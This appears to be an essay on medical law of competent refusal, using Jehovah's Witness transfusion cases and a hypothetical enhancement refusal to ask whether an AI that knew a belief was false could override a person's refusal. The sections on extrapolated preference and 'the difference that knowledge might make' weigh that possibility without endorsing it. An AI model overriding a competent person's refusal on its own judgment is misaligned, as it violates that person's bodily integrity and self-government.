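# Refusing enhancement because of a disputed belief: what medical law on competent refusal implies for an AI

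## A refusal that rests on a disputed belief

English and American law allow a competent adult to refuse medical treatment, even when it would save her life and her doctors think her reasons mistaken. Courts and legislators developed this rule mostly for illness and injury, but people may also refuse an enhancement, a treatment that would make a healthy person stronger, sharper or longer-lived. Some would refuse even a safe enhancement because of a factual, religious or metaphysical belief that others think false. An AI that knew the belief was false could respect the refusal, argue against the belief, or do what the person would want without it. The closest legal precedents concern Jehovah's Witnesses, a Christian denomination whose members have long refused blood transfusions.

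Miriam, a hypothetical patient, is healthy. Her doctor offers her a safe treatment that would greatly extend her healthy life, and she says no. There are five versions of this story, and her answer sounds the same in each.

| Version | Why Miriam refuses | Kind of ground | What could show her to be mistaken |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | She thinks the treatment causes dementia. It does not. | Empirical error | Medical trials |
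| B | She thinks her church forbids it. It does not. | Error about her own religion | The church's texts or its leaders |
| C | She thinks God forbids it. | Religious conviction | Nothing that a doctor or court could produce |
| D | She thinks the treated person would no longer be her. | Metaphysical view | Philosophical argument, if anything |
| E | She believes nothing false and values a natural lifespan. | Value | Nothing, since she has made no error |

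The mistake in version B is about an institution, although it looks religious, and a letter from the right bishop could correct it. In version D, Miriam may agree with her doctor about every cell the treatment would alter and still deny that the person who existed afterward would be her, so more biological information would not resolve their disagreement.

In versions A to D, but not E, Miriam's refusal is belief-dependent, meaning she would withdraw it if she stopped holding a certain belief. Real people are often harder to classify because they have several reasons at once. If the Miriam who fears dementia also cared about a natural lifespan, she might still refuse after being reassured about dementia, in which case her refusal never depended on that fear.

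An enhancement is an intervention that raises a healthy person's abilities or lifespan beyond the normal range, as opposed to treating illness. *Human Enhancement*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, similarly gives the standard definition as a biomedical intervention that improves form or functioning beyond what health requires. On that definition, whether an intervention is an enhancement depends on who receives it and why. An operation to strengthen the ankle may be a treatment for one patient and an enhancement for a cyclist who wants a competitive edge. Miriam is well, so the drug she is offered would be an enhancement for her, even if it might treat an illness in someone else.

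Capacity is the legal ability to make a particular decision at a particular time, and a person who has it is competent. Under the *Mental Capacity Act 2005*, which applies in England and Wales, doctors must assume that a patient has capacity unless someone establishes that she lacks it, and they may not treat her as unable to decide merely because her decision is unwise. Turning down decades of healthy life does not by itself make Miriam incompetent in any of the five versions.

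### Honouring, correcting and overriding

Miriam's doctor, or an AI in the doctor's place, can respond in three ways. The first is to honour her refusal and leave her untreated. The second is to correct her belief by telling her that it is false and why, and then leave the decision to her. The third is to override her refusal and treat her anyway.

A doctor can correct the belief behind a refusal and still honour the refusal. The doctor can explain to Miriam that the treatment does not cause dementia, and accept her decision if she still refuses. Ford (1964), in *Refusal of Blood Transfusions by Jehovah's Witnesses*, recommended much the same course for blood transfusions. Ford, a Jesuit, had no doubt that the Witnesses misread the Bible, and expected everyone concerned to try to persuade the patient. If that failed, he thought the doctor had no further moral obligation to act. He would have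 allowed force against someone who believed, through religious error, that he must kill himself by some positive act, but he considered declining an artificial means of staying alive an entirely different matter.

The argument is based on conscience. Catholic moralists distinguish ordinary means of preserving life, which a person must accept, from extraordinary means, which she may decline, and they hold that a patient's own fears and misconceptions can affect which means are extraordinary. Ford reasoned that a sincere Witness who took blood while convinced that it offended God would sin, so the conviction makes an everyday procedure extraordinary for that patient even though the conviction is wrong. Ford borrows the moralists' stock example of a dying Carthusian monk who refuses the meat his doctors think he needs, out of love for the Rule of his order, which he has misunderstood. The moralists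 excuse him. The monk's case resembles Miriam's version B, but Ford does not discuss whether anyone should show him the Rule. In Miriam's case, the equivalent would surely be the first thing to try.

One can argue for overriding Miriam's refusal by appealing to her own values, without claiming that someone else's are better. The appeal is to her extrapolated preference, meaning someone else's estimate of what she would want after specified improvements in her knowledge and reasoning. Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)* explains the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky's proposal that a superintelligence act on what humanity would want if it knew more and thought faster, where those wishes agree. It gives a simple example of extrapolation in which someone asks a friend for orange juice. The friend finds only lemonade in the refrigerator and brings that, assuming the thirsty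 person would ask for lemonade if they knew what was there.

Nobody in the lemonade story refuses anything, whereas Miriam has refused what her doctor offered. Arbital also counts it as unhelpful to serve a vegetarian the pepperoni pizza that would taste best to them, so extrapolation in this sense does not simply put appetite above conviction. A vegetarian whose conviction rests on a factual mistake would be a harder case, and closer to Miriam's.

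It is fairly easy to estimate what Miriam would want in versions A, B and E. In A and B she would accept the treatment once she knew the facts, and in E she would still refuse. In version C, whoever makes the estimate first has to decide whether there is a God who forbids the treatment. In version D, they have to take a position on what makes someone the same person over time, or conclude that the question has no answer.

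### Jehovah's Witnesses and blood

The Witnesses emerged in nineteenth-century America and reported 9.2 million members worldwide in 2025, according to an Associated Press story in the Jamaica Gleaner, *Jehovah's Witnesses allow blood-derived products* (2026). They share many beliefs with other Christians but differ over the nature of Jesus and biblical prophecy. Almost no one else shares their beliefs about transfusions.

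Jehovah's Witnesses base the refusal on three Bible passages, which they quote in *Religious and Ethical Position on Medical Therapy and Related Matters*, a document for clinicians. In Genesis 9, after the flood, God permits Noah to eat animals but not "flesh with its life—its blood". In Leviticus 17, a hunter must pour out an animal's blood and cover it with dust. In Acts 15, the apostles and elders in Jerusalem tell converts who were not Jews to abstain from blood and a few other things.

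The Witnesses acknowledge that none of these verses mentions medicine, and they explain how the verses apply to it in an older booklet, *Jehovah's Witnesses and the Question of Blood*. They believe that blood represents life, which belongs to God, and that pouring it out gives the life back. They accept that the death of Jesus released Christians from the law of Moses, so Leviticus alone could not bind a patient today. They rely instead on the command to Noah and on Acts. The command came before Moses and, because they hold that everyone alive descends from Noah, it applies to everyone. Acts then renews it for Christians and lists it beside idolatry and fornication, so the Witnesses infer that it is a moral rule and not only a dietary one.

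The Witnesses' last step is to argue that the command to abstain from blood covers transfusion as well as eating. They reason that a patient whose doctor says to abstain from an antibiotic, after an allergic reaction to the tablets, would not conclude that injections were safe. They also argue that an emergency does not suspend the command, because in the first book of Samuel, King Saul's famished soldiers eat meat with the blood still in it and Saul calls it a sin.

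Ford disputes almost every link after the first. According to Ford, most interpreters read the decree in Acts as a local, temporary measure, addressed to converts in Antioch, Syria and Cilicia so that their meals would not shock Jewish Christians. Within a few years Paul, who had helped deliver the decree, told the Corinthians they could eat meat offered to idols, which the decree had also forbidden. Ford adds that even if eating blood were still forbidden, it would be "a long jump" to conclude that a transfusion is eating.

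Ford and the Witnesses agree that God exists, gives commands and speaks through the Bible. They disagree about whom a first-century letter was meant to bind, and whether a transfusion is similar enough to eating for the letter to apply. A conviction such as Miriam's in version C can likewise combine several beliefs, some of which historians can debate using ordinary evidence. An AI that knew everything about the ancient Mediterranean but had no opinion about God would still know something relevant to a Witness's refusal.

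Versions B and C can also be hard to tell apart in practice. In *Jehovah's Witnesses and autonomy*, the philosopher Gregory Bock (2012) repeats a list of Witness doctrines compiled by the critic Osamu Muramoto. It includes the beliefs that Jesus Christ appointed the denomination's governing body to lead the Witnesses and that nobody can understand the Bible without that body's interpretation. For a person who believes this, "my church forbids it" and "God forbids it" are nearly the same claim. The two versions can still be distinguished in some cases. According to the denomination's announcement, *Each Witness Now Decides Whether to Accept or Donate Main Blood Components*, only whole blood has been forbidden since September 2026, and red cells, white cells, platelets and plasma are a matter of conscience. A member who hasn't heard this and refuses red cells only because she thinks her religion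 still forbids them is in Miriam's position in version B. Her mistake would be partly excusable, because some official pages for clinicians still gave the old rule two days after the announcement, according to *Jehovah's Witness Blood Policy 2026* (2026) by AJWRB, a group that campaigns for reform.

A Witness believes that far more than the operation is at stake. The Witnesses' booklet describes the issue as their relationship with their Creator. According to the doctrines Bock lists, God will soon destroy all mankind except faithful Witnesses, who will live forever on earth, and salvation depends on how well a person performs as a loyal member. In 1961 their magazine, *The Watchtower*, added the earthly penalty of expulsion for a member who accepted blood and would not repent. A Witness who believes all this and refuses a transfusion is risking some decades of life to gain eternal life,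 so her refusal does not mean she is indifferent to living. Anyone who shared her beliefs and wanted to live would have reason to make the same choice.

Her acceptance of other medical care fits that reading. According to the Witnesses' guidance in *Religious and Ethical Position on Medical Therapy*, they accept the vast majority of treatments, leave vaccination and organ transplants to the individual, and reject faith healing. More than 2,000 liaison committees help hospitals treat Witness patients without transfusion. The Witnesses also deny that refusing blood is suicide, since the patient wants to survive and accepts all other help offered. Their booklet describes a 34-year-old man, bleeding badly from a colon tumour, who was willing to have any operation without a transfusion. His haemoglobin fell to 2.4 grams, against a normal 14 or 15, and he lived. The booklet was written to persuade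 doctors, so it is unsurprising that the patient it describes survived. Bock cites an estimate of roughly a thousand deaths a year from refused transfusions, but he takes it from an earlier work and does not examine it.

Jehovah's Witnesses can die from refusing blood, and most onlookers think the belief behind the refusal is false, but courts have upheld their right to refuse. Rafael Escandon and Ian Wolfe, in Bioethics Today's *The End of an Absolute* (2026), single out the Illinois case of Bernice Brooks. Brooks had made clear she would not accept blood, but a court appointed a conservator to consent in her place, and her doctors transfused her. The Illinois Supreme Court reversed the authorisation in 1965. The case became an important statement of the principle that doctors cannot override a competent adult's religious refusal just because they believe treatment would save her life.

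### The difference that knowledge might make

Nobody at Brooks's bedside could have found out whether God objects to transfusions. According to Bock, Kate McMahon-Parkes, another writer on consent, holds that doctors are not qualified to judge whether religious beliefs are rational and that outsiders cannot decide between conflicting traditions. Bock doubts that ordinary evidence would change a Witness's mind in any case. It seems to him that only evidence from the afterlife or from God could.

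Discussions of superintelligent AI, meaning AI far better than any human at gathering evidence and reasoning from it, assume that the AI could know things that doctors and judges don't. In Yudkowsky's proposal, the AI would work out what people would want if they knew everything it knew, and the proposal doesn't exclude knowledge of theology or metaphysics. Suppose, then, that an AI knows that no God forbids Miriam's treatment, or that she would still be the same person afterward. It tells her, and she understands but doesn't believe it and refuses again. Unlike a doctor or a judge, the AI couldn't justify leaving her untreated by saying that it doesn't know the truth about God or the self. Does that give it a reason to treat her that the doctor and the judge lacked?

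The answer depends on why people hold back. If they do so because nobody can tell whether Miriam is right, that reason doesn't apply to an AI that knows. But if they hold back because the life and the body are hers, the AI may tell her what it knows and do no more. Ignorance cannot explain all the restraint that people show, since Ford was sure that the Witnesses were wrong and still would not have forced blood on an adult. But being certain, as Ford was, is different from knowing, as the AI does. People have often been certain that someone else's religion was false, and the rule against acting on such certainty may exist largely because they were so often mistaken.

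## What the law protects when a competent adult refuses treatment

A patient's refusal of treatment binds her doctors if she is an adult with capacity, has adequate information and decides freely. A refusal that meets these conditions is a competent refusal, and she may make it for any reason, even a false one, or for none.

Lord Donaldson gave the best-known English statement of the rule in the Court of Appeal's *Re T* (1992), a case about a young woman whose mother was a Jehovah's Witness. He wrote that an adult who suffers from no mental incapacity has "an absolute right to choose" whether to accept a treatment, refuse it or take another on offer. The right extends to decisions that other people think foolish, and it holds whether the patient's reasons are "rational, irrational, unknown or even non-existent". A doctor who treats the patient anyway commits trespass to the person, a civil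 wrong, and perhaps a crime. According to *Decision on treatment did not cover emergency*, The Independent's law report of the case, Lord Donaldson acknowledged a very strong competing public interest but held that the right existed in spite of it.

Lord Donaldson also warned that a patient may have the right to choose without having exercised it. The judges found that Miss T had made no refusal that was binding in the emergency, so they let her doctors give her blood. He added, in a passage quoted in the Global Health and Human Rights Database's *In re T*, that a more serious decision requires a greater capacity. High stakes can therefore justify examining the patient's state of mind more closely, but they don't entitle anyone to judge whether her reasons are good.

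Lord Donaldson explained that if an unconscious patient has made no choice, her doctors may treat her in her best interests, and an estimate of what she would have chosen helps them judge what those are. A doctor who learned that she was a Jehovah's Witness, but had no evidence that she refused blood, would put off a transfusion for as long as possible. But if she has clearly refused in advance, speculation about what she would have chosen cannot justify overriding her refusal. Lord Donaldson was considering what she would have chosen with the beliefs she actually held. An extrapolated preference is more speculative, because it also requires someone to imagine her without her errors, so it would be odd if it had more authority.

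Parliament later put much of this into the *Mental Capacity Act 2005*. The Act presumes capacity and protects unwise decisions. It also forbids anyone to treat a person as unable to decide until all practicable steps to help her decide have failed. Its best-interests rule applies only to people who lack capacity. In all five versions, even if Miriam's doctor is certain that the treatment would be good for her, that opinion gives the doctor no power to impose it while she has capacity.

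### Georgetown, Brooks and Malette

In *Schloendorff v. Society of New York Hospital* (1914), the American judge Benjamin Cardozo wrote that every adult of sound mind has a right to determine what is done with her own body. Half a century later, American judges still disagreed about whether that right covered a patient who would die without the treatment she refused. Most of the cases that forced them to decide involved Jehovah's Witnesses.

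In September 1963, Jesse Jones, a 25-year-old Jehovah's Witness with a seven-month-old child, was in Georgetown University's hospital in Washington. She had lost about two thirds of her blood from a ruptured ulcer, and she and her husband refused a transfusion. One judge declined to intervene, so the hospital's lawyers went to another, J. Skelly Wright of the federal court of appeals, who drove to the hospital. The husband told Wright that he would not consent, but if a court ordered the blood, the responsibility would not be his. Wright then spoke to Mrs Jones. The only words he could make out were "Against my will." He asked whether she would oppose a transfusion that the court allowed, and understood her to indicate that it would then not be her responsibility. He signed the order, and she survived.

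In *Application of the President and Directors of Georgetown College* (1964), Wright gave several reasons for ordering the transfusion. Mrs Jones was too ill to decide competently. The state could stop a mother from abandoning her infant, and dying was the most complete form of abandonment. The hospital should not have to choose between letting her die and risking liability for treating her. She also wanted to live, and Wright understood her religion to forbid her to consent to a transfusion but not to hold her responsible for one that a court imposed.

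That last reason comes close to an argument from extrapolated preference, although Wright did not try to correct Mrs Jones's beliefs. He accepted her religion, as he understood it, and looked for a way to give her what she wanted within it. His evidence was a few barely audible words from a dying woman, and other Jehovah's Witnesses have felt very differently about transfusions that courts imposed on them.

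Judge Warren Burger, later Chief Justice of the United States, thought the court should never have taken the case. He cited Justice Louis Brandeis on the right to be let alone, and argued that Brandeis meant it to protect foolish and even absurd ideas as well as sensible beliefs and well-founded feelings. Burger thought this included refusing medical treatment at great risk.

The Supreme Court of Illinois took much the same view a year later in *In re Brooks' Estate* (1965), when it reversed the order that had let doctors transfuse Bernice Brooks. She had told her doctor repeatedly over about two years that she would not take blood, and she and her husband had signed a release freeing him and the hospital from liability. The lower court had appointed a conservator without notifying either of them. She had no young children. These facts made her case easier than Mrs Jones's, but the court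 also relied on the constitutional guarantee of religious freedom. It held that even if the judges thought her beliefs "unwise, foolish or ridiculous", only an overriding danger to society could justify forcing treatment on her.

Unlike Brooks, who got a ruling in her favour but no money, the Canadian patient Georgette Malette also won damages. In 1979 she arrived unconscious at a hospital in northern Ontario after a road accident. A nurse found a signed card in Malette's purse asking that nobody give her blood under any circumstances. Dr David Shulman knew about the card, concluded that she would die without blood, and transfused her. Malette's daughter arrived some hours later and told him to stop, but he continued. Malette recovered and sued. The trial judge awarded her $20,000 for battery, meaning physical contact without consent, and Ontario's Court of Appeal upheld the award in *Malette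 v. Shulman* (1990).

Shulman argued that the card could not count as an informed refusal, because nobody had explained to Mrs Malette the dangers of this particular emergency, and that she might have changed her mind since signing it. The judges replied that he had no evidence for either doubt. They accepted that he had acted in good faith and may well have saved her life, but held that he was not entitled to second-guess her decision or judge the religious principles behind it. Two years later, the trial judge in *Re T* found no earlier case exactly on point but called *Malette* "very close", as the Court of Appeal recorded.

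### The interests of the state

American courts usually weigh a patient's refusal against four state interests: preserving life, protecting innocent third parties, preventing suicide and maintaining the ethical integrity of the medical profession. The highest court of Massachusetts listed them in *Superintendent of Belchertown State School v. Saikewicz* (1977), a case about chemotherapy for a man with a severe intellectual disability. Wright had appealed to some version of all four.

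These four interests have generally failed to override a competent adult's refusal. New Jersey's highest court relied on the preservation of life in 1971 to uphold a transfusion for a 22-year-old Witness, but had moved away from that position by 1985. Courts answer the concern about suicide as the Witnesses themselves do, by saying that the patient does not want to die. Lord Donaldson made the same point when he described Miss T's case as one about the right to choose how to live. The medical profession's integrity has counted for less as doctors have come to see respecting refusals as part of their own ethics. The interest in protecting third parties, chiefly young children, has lasted longest, but in *Norwood Hospital v. Munoz* (1991) the Massachusetts court weighed all four interests and still held that a Witness with a young son could refuse blood.

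No court has recognized a state interest in people having true beliefs. A state that wanted to treat Miriam because she was mistaken about dementia, or about God, would have to show that her mistake threatened an interest that courts already recognize.

### *Pindo Mulla v. Spain*

The most important recent ruling, the European Court of Human Rights' *Case of Pindo Mulla v. Spain* (2024), concerns a woman who had done nearly everything the law required of her. Rosa Pindo Mulla, an Ecuadorian Jehovah's Witness living in Soria, in northern Spain, learned in 2017 that she had a fibroid, a growth in the womb, and that she should have surgery. That August she signed two documents. One was an advance directive that forbade transfusions of whole blood, red cells, white cells, platelets or plasma under any circumstances, even to save her life, and accepted all treatment without blood. Three witnesses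 also signed it, and she lodged it with the regional register, where the Soria hospital could read it electronically. The other, which she carried with her, was a power of attorney that repeated the refusal and named two friends to speak for her.

In June 2018 she began to bleed heavily. A doctor in Soria proposed a transfusion, but she refused and signed the hospital's refusal form. The next day a haematologist warned her that further bleeding could threaten her life, and noted that she "consciously refuses any transfusion". Her haemoglobin had fallen from 12.2 grams per decilitre to 4.7 in about two days. The hospital sent her by ambulance to La Paz, a Madrid hospital known for treating patients without transfusions. She expected doctors there to consider blocking the arteries that fed the fibroid, a much less invasive procedure than removing the womb.

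At 12:36, soon after the ambulance left, three anaesthetists at La Paz sent a fax to the duty judge in Madrid. They wrote that a Jehovah's Witness with active bleeding and very low haemoglobin was on her way, that she would be very unstable on arrival, and that she had verbally rejected "all types of treatment". In fact she had rejected only blood, and had done so in writing. They left out her name, her age, the form she had signed the night before and her advance directive. The judge consulted a forensic doctor, who replied that nobody knew whether the patient was able to consent, and a prosecutor, who saw no reliable evidence that she had refused. An hour after the fax, the judge authorised whatever treatment was necessary to save her life.

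Pindo Mulla was conscious in the ambulance and fully alert when she reached Madrid, but nobody had consulted her. Nobody there told her about the judge's order or followed the usual consent procedure. Surgeons removed her womb and gave her three transfusions of red cells. She found out the next day, and later described the transfusions as "like a rape of my person". Mrs Jones may have felt differently in 1963, but Pindo Mulla plainly did not think the order had made the blood harmless to her.

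According to the denomination's account, *Grand Chamber of the European Court Upholds Patient Autonomy for Jehovah's Witnesses*, she presented her directive to her doctors before treatment. But the judges found that in Madrid she produced no document and did not repeat her refusal, because she still thought she was there for the other procedure. She had, however, told a La Paz doctor her position by telephone from the ambulance.

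Her appeals in Spain failed, partly because of a missing signature. The provincial court held that a refusal had to be in writing, and the copy of the Soria form she had obtained from the hospital had only the doctor's signature. In 2020 the same hospital gave her a copy with both signatures, and no one has explained the difference.

In September 2024, all seventeen judges of the Grand Chamber, which hears the European Court of Human Rights' most important cases, ruled that Spain had violated Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights. Article 8 protects private life, and the judges read it in the light of Article 9, which protects thought, conscience and religion. They affirmed that in ordinary health care a competent adult may refuse treatment even if the consequences are fatal. Unlike Lord Donaldson, they did not call this right absolute. Article 8 is a qualified right, and when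 a patient's life is in immediate danger the state must also consider her right to life.

The judges explained how to reconcile protecting life with respecting autonomy in an emergency. A refusal binds doctors only if they know of it, the patient made it freely, with legal capacity and an understanding of what it implies, and it is clear, specific and still her position. If there are reasonable grounds to doubt any of this, doctors or judges must make reasonable efforts to resolve the doubt. If they can't, they may save her life without failing to respect her autonomy. In Pindo Mulla's case, the duty judge had relied on wrong and incomplete information, nobody had properly examined whether the patient could still decide for herself, and the Spanish appeal courts had corrected neither fault.

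Pindo Mulla asked for 45,000 euros in damages and received 12,000, plus 14,000 for her costs. Eight of the seventeen judges would have awarded no damages. They stressed that the court had faulted how Spain reached the decision and had not ruled on what the decision should have been. They also noted that she was alive because of the transfusions, and that her lawyer, asked at the hearing whether she would have been prepared to die, replied that she had wished to live and still did.

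Other critics thought the ruling gave her too little protection. Judge Ktistakis, joined by one colleague, agreed that Spain had violated her rights but called the court's approach "rather paternalistic". Lesseliers (2024), in *Pindo Mulla v. Spain*, argues that a conflict of rights makes sense between two people, but the judges had set a woman's right to life, which she had not invoked, against her own autonomy. He believes they would have reached the same result under almost any right, because they mainly examined who had failed to pass on which document. He also thinks that a religious refusal deserved especially strong protection and that reading Article 8 in the light of Article 9 added little. Brzozowski (2025), in *Pindo Mulla v Spain*, raises a similar worry in his subtitle, about whether religion is missing from the equation.

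The criticism is largely fair, because a state could comply with much of the ruling by improving its paperwork. But the only doubts the judges accepted as a reason to treat were about whether the patient really refused. They did not suggest that doctors could also treat a patient because they doubted that God forbids blood.

### When the patient can no longer speak

The European Court of Human Rights clarified the limits of the ruling within two months, in *Case of Lindholm and the Estate after Leif Lindholm v. Denmark* (2024). Leif Lindholm, a 67-year-old Witness, fell through a roof in 2014. He was disoriented when he reached hospital and later lost consciousness. He was carrying a signed directive refusing blood, and his family repeated the refusal to the staff, who tried other measures for two days. When his haemoglobin had fallen to 3.4 and pressure was building in his brain, the chief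 physician gave him one bag of blood. Lindholm died a month after the accident, from causes unrelated to the transfusion.

The physician testified that he had never doubted what the family told him about Lindholm's wishes. But under Danish law, a refusal of blood binds doctors only if the patient makes it during the current illness, after a health professional has explained the consequences, and Lindholm had been unable to do so. The European Court of Human Rights unanimously found no violation. It held that each state may decide whether to make advance directives binding, and accepted Denmark's reason for not doing so, that an unconscious patient might have preferred to live if awake. The judgment became final in March 2025. Brzozowski expects the approach to disappoint Jehovah's Witnesses.

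Danish law thus gives some weight to a guess that the patient may have changed his mind, even against a written refusal. This is different from guessing that he would have changed it if he had known the truth about God.

The court relied on both cases in *Medmoune v. France*, decided in February 2026, in which a man had asked in advance for doctors to keep him alive. After a serious road accident, his doctors judged further life support inappropriate and sought to withdraw it over his family's objections. The judges found no violation of his right to life. Mental Capacity Law and Policy's *Withdrawing clinically inappropriate life-sustaining treatment* reports that they cited guidance that autonomy does not give a patient a right to every treatment he requests. Tan (2026), in *Medmoune v France*, sees the case as marking the point where a patient's consent gives way to medical opinion. That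 limit applies to what a patient can demand. A competent patient's power to refuse is much stronger, which suggests that the law protects more than a general interest in getting what one wants.

### Body, self-government and conscience

The power to refuse protects at least three things, and the cases often run them together.

One thing the law protects is bodily integrity. Shulman wronged Mrs Malette by putting blood into her body without permission, and neither his skill nor his motives changed that. A person who refuses for a bad reason has still refused. If the treatment is an injection, giving it to Miriam against her will is the same kind of wrong whether she refused because she feared dementia, because she feared God, or because she did not want a longer life.

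Another interest is self-government, or directing one's own life. False beliefs matter more to this interest. In version A, Miriam wants a long and healthy life but is turning one down because she wrongly believes the treatment causes dementia, so her choice defeats her own purpose. Overriding her might bring her closer to the life she is trying to lead. But if people lost the right to govern their lives whenever they made a mistake, the best-informed people would govern everyone else. The law instead requires that the patient have adequate information before she decides. Miriam's doctor therefore has to tell her that the treatment does not cause dementia. She is free to disbelieve this, provided that her disbelief does not show that she lacks capacity.

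The third is conscience, and American courts have expressly declined to judge whose beliefs are right. In *United States v. Ballard* (1944), a fraud case against the leaders of a religious movement who claimed to heal the sick, the Supreme Court held that jurors could consider whether the defendants believed their claims but not whether the claims were true. *Thomas v. Review Board* (1981) is closer to Miriam's situation. Eddie Thomas, a Witness, left his factory job when his employer moved him to making tank turrets. Another Witness at the factory saw nothing unscriptural in the work, and Indiana denied Thomas unemployment benefits. The Supreme Court ruled for Thomas and refused to decide which man understood their religion correctly.

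Those cases concerned fraud and unemployment benefits, not medicine, but their reasoning would easily cover version C. It would also give some protection to version B, in which Miriam misunderstands her own church, as long as her belief is sincere. Version A is less naturally described as a matter of conscience, because she is worried about a side effect. The rule on competent refusal protects her there too, so religious freedom cannot be its only basis.

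Lord Donaldson's rule gives a further reason to doubt that judges hold back only because they don't know the truth about God. It protects even a patient who has no reason for refusing, and so no belief behind her refusal that could turn out to be true. A sceptic can reply that judges need a broad rule because they would make too many mistakes if they tried to sort good reasons from bad. That is a respectable defence for human judges, but a weaker one for an AI that seldom made such mistakes. The case for bodily integrity does not weaken in the same way, because Shulman had to pay Mrs Malette damages even though he was probably right that she needed blood.

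## When a false belief shows that a person cannot decide

A false belief does not invalidate a competent adult's refusal, but sometimes it is a symptom of an illness that has left the person unable to decide. A doctor who wanted legal grounds to treat Miriam would have to argue that her mistake shows she lacks capacity. Judges have heard that argument about patients whose mistakes were far more obvious than hers.

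### The two steps of the English test

The Mental Capacity Act 2005 begins with a functional test. A person is unable to make a decision if she cannot understand the relevant information, retain it, use or weigh it in deciding, or communicate her decision. Failing any one of these is enough, but none is very demanding. Under section 3 of the Act, which the Court of Protection's *CT (Capacity), Re* (2025) reproduces, she understands the information if she can follow an explanation given in simple language or with visual aids. She needs to retain the information only for a short time. The relevant information includes the reasonably foreseeable consequences of each choice and of failing to choose.

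The test measures ability, so a person does not fail it merely because she has not yet heard the information. The official Code of Practice tells assessors to give her the information before they judge whether she understands it. If the Miriam who fears dementia has never seen the trial results, her ignorance of them does not show that she is unable to decide.

The second step is to show that the inability results from an impairment of, or a disturbance in the functioning of, the mind or brain. The impairment or disturbance can be temporary, as in drunkenness, and does not need a formal diagnosis. Anyone who claims that a person lacks capacity must prove both the inability and its cause on the balance of probabilities. In *A Local Authority v JB* (2021), the Supreme Court held that assessors must establish the inability before they ask about its cause. An assessor who started from a diagnosis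 might assume that the patient could not decide.

An ordinary Jehovah's Witness would not be found to lack capacity even if her faith stopped her from weighing a transfusion as her doctors would like, because the second step requires an impairment of the mind and faith is not one. Ireland left this step out of its 2015 capacity law, as Mental Capacity Law and Policy's *When does disbelieving your doctor shade into incapacity* points out, so an Irish Witness is judged by the functional test alone.

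### Whether a patient must believe her doctors

The Act does not mention belief, but an earlier English test did. In 1993 a 68-year-old man known as C developed gangrene in his foot. He had paranoid schizophrenia and lived in Broadmoor, a high-security psychiatric hospital. A surgeon put his chance of surviving without an amputation at about 15 per cent. C said he would rather die with two feet than live with one. He also believed that he had had an international career in medicine and had never lost a patient. Less drastic treatment saved him, but the surgeon's hospital would not promise not to amputate in future, so he asked the High Court to forbid an amputation without his consent.

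In *Re C* (1994), Mr Justice Thorpe divided a patient's decision into three stages: taking in and retaining the information, believing it, and weighing it to reach a choice. He found that C believed what the surgeon had told him "in his own way", and granted the injunction. C's imaginary career did not count against him because it did not affect whether he understood the choice about his foot.

Three years later, the Court of Appeal dropped belief as a separate stage of the test. *Re MB* (1997) concerned a woman who had agreed to a caesarean but panicked whenever the anaesthetist approached with a needle. Lady Justice Butler-Sloss held that fear had temporarily left the woman unable to decide. She asked only whether a patient could understand and retain the information, and use and weigh it. She said that if a phobia or compulsion stifled a patient's belief in the information, the patient's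 decision may not be a true one.

Mr Justice Munby made belief part of the test again in *Local Authority X v MM* (2007), shortly before the Act took effect. He reasoned that someone who does not believe a piece of information does not truly understand it and cannot use or weigh it, so belief needed no stage of its own. He cited *Re MB*, which had not gone that far. Other judges followed him, and Mental Health Law Online's *Hemachandran v Thirumalesh* lists decisions from 2019 and 2023 that made the same mistake.

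Munby was surely wrong that a person must believe information to understand it. A doctor can understand the Jehovah's Witnesses' doctrine on blood without believing it. Munby's claim that a person must believe information to weigh it is more plausible, because a patient who is certain that her doctors are wrong will give their warnings little weight. But she can still ask herself what she would want if they turned out to be right, as people who distrust their doctors often do.

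### Sudiksha Thirumalesh

The Court of Appeal corrected Munby's error in a case about a young woman who did not believe she was about to die. Sudiksha Thirumalesh had a rare mitochondrial disease that had damaged her muscles, kidneys, sight and hearing, but she was studying for A levels at a mainstream school. According to the judgment, *Thirumalesh Chellamal Hemachandran v Sudiksha Thirumalesh* (2024), she entered intensive care in Birmingham in August 2022 with pneumonia and Covid, and her doctors were never able to take her off the ventilator. She remained fully conscious and spoke through a voice box.

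By March 2023 her doctors wanted to move her to palliative care and limit her dialysis, which her consultant called unpleasant, distressing and increasingly impossible to maintain. Sudiksha, who was 19, wanted to stay alive long enough to try an experimental treatment in America or Canada. She told a psychiatrist, "I want to die trying to live." In July she stopped breathing twice within four days. The hospital trust then asked the Court of Protection, which hears cases under the Act, to approve palliative care.

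Sudiksha knew that her disease was progressive and might one day kill her, but she did not believe she had only days or weeks left. She blamed long Covid for her decline, and she had outlived her doctors' expectations more than once. Two psychiatrists thought she had capacity. One of them, Dr Mynors-Wallis, had first reported that she lacked it, without interviewing her, because she refused to speak to him. He changed his mind once they met. The Official Solicitor, a state lawyer who represents people who may lack capacity, also thought she could decide. Only the trust disagreed, arguing that she was deluded.

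Mrs Justice Roberts agreed with the trust in August 2023. She held that a person must believe information to be reliable and true in order to use or weigh it, so Sudiksha failed the functional test. Roberts then had to identify an impairment, though no clinician had diagnosed one. Mental Capacity Law and Policy reports that she identified it as the combined effect of a year of painful treatment, other patients dying nearby, fear of death, and an irrational refusal to consider any alternative.

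The Official Solicitor objected that the trust's argument was circular because it used the same disbelief to prove both the inability and its cause. Roberts answered that she had relied on the whole trauma of intensive care. Her answer is only partly convincing, because her own list of contributing causes included the refusal to accept the prognosis. If a judge can infer an impairment from the belief it is supposed to explain, the second step does not protect people whose beliefs seem strange enough.

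Sudiksha died 35 days later, before any court had decided what was in her best interests. Her parents still appealed, and won in July 2024. In the judgment quoted in Mental Capacity Law and Policy's *Belief and mental capacity*, Lady Justice King held that the Act does not require belief, either as a separate test or as an implied part of understanding or weighing. A lack of belief may lead a court to conclude that the patient fails the functional test, but it does not settle the question. The trust had moved to much the same position during the hearing. King thought it dangerous to add the word "belief" because it either repeats the statutory question or leads people to ask a different and legally mistaken one.

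King also found that Roberts had not given enough reason for rejecting the experts' unanimous opinion. Sudiksha was conscious, had no identifiable mental illness, and had told two psychiatrists that she wanted to die trying to live. King thought a court would need a great deal of evidence to find that such a person could not decide. Sudiksha's words suggest that she took the possibility of dying into account when she made her choice.

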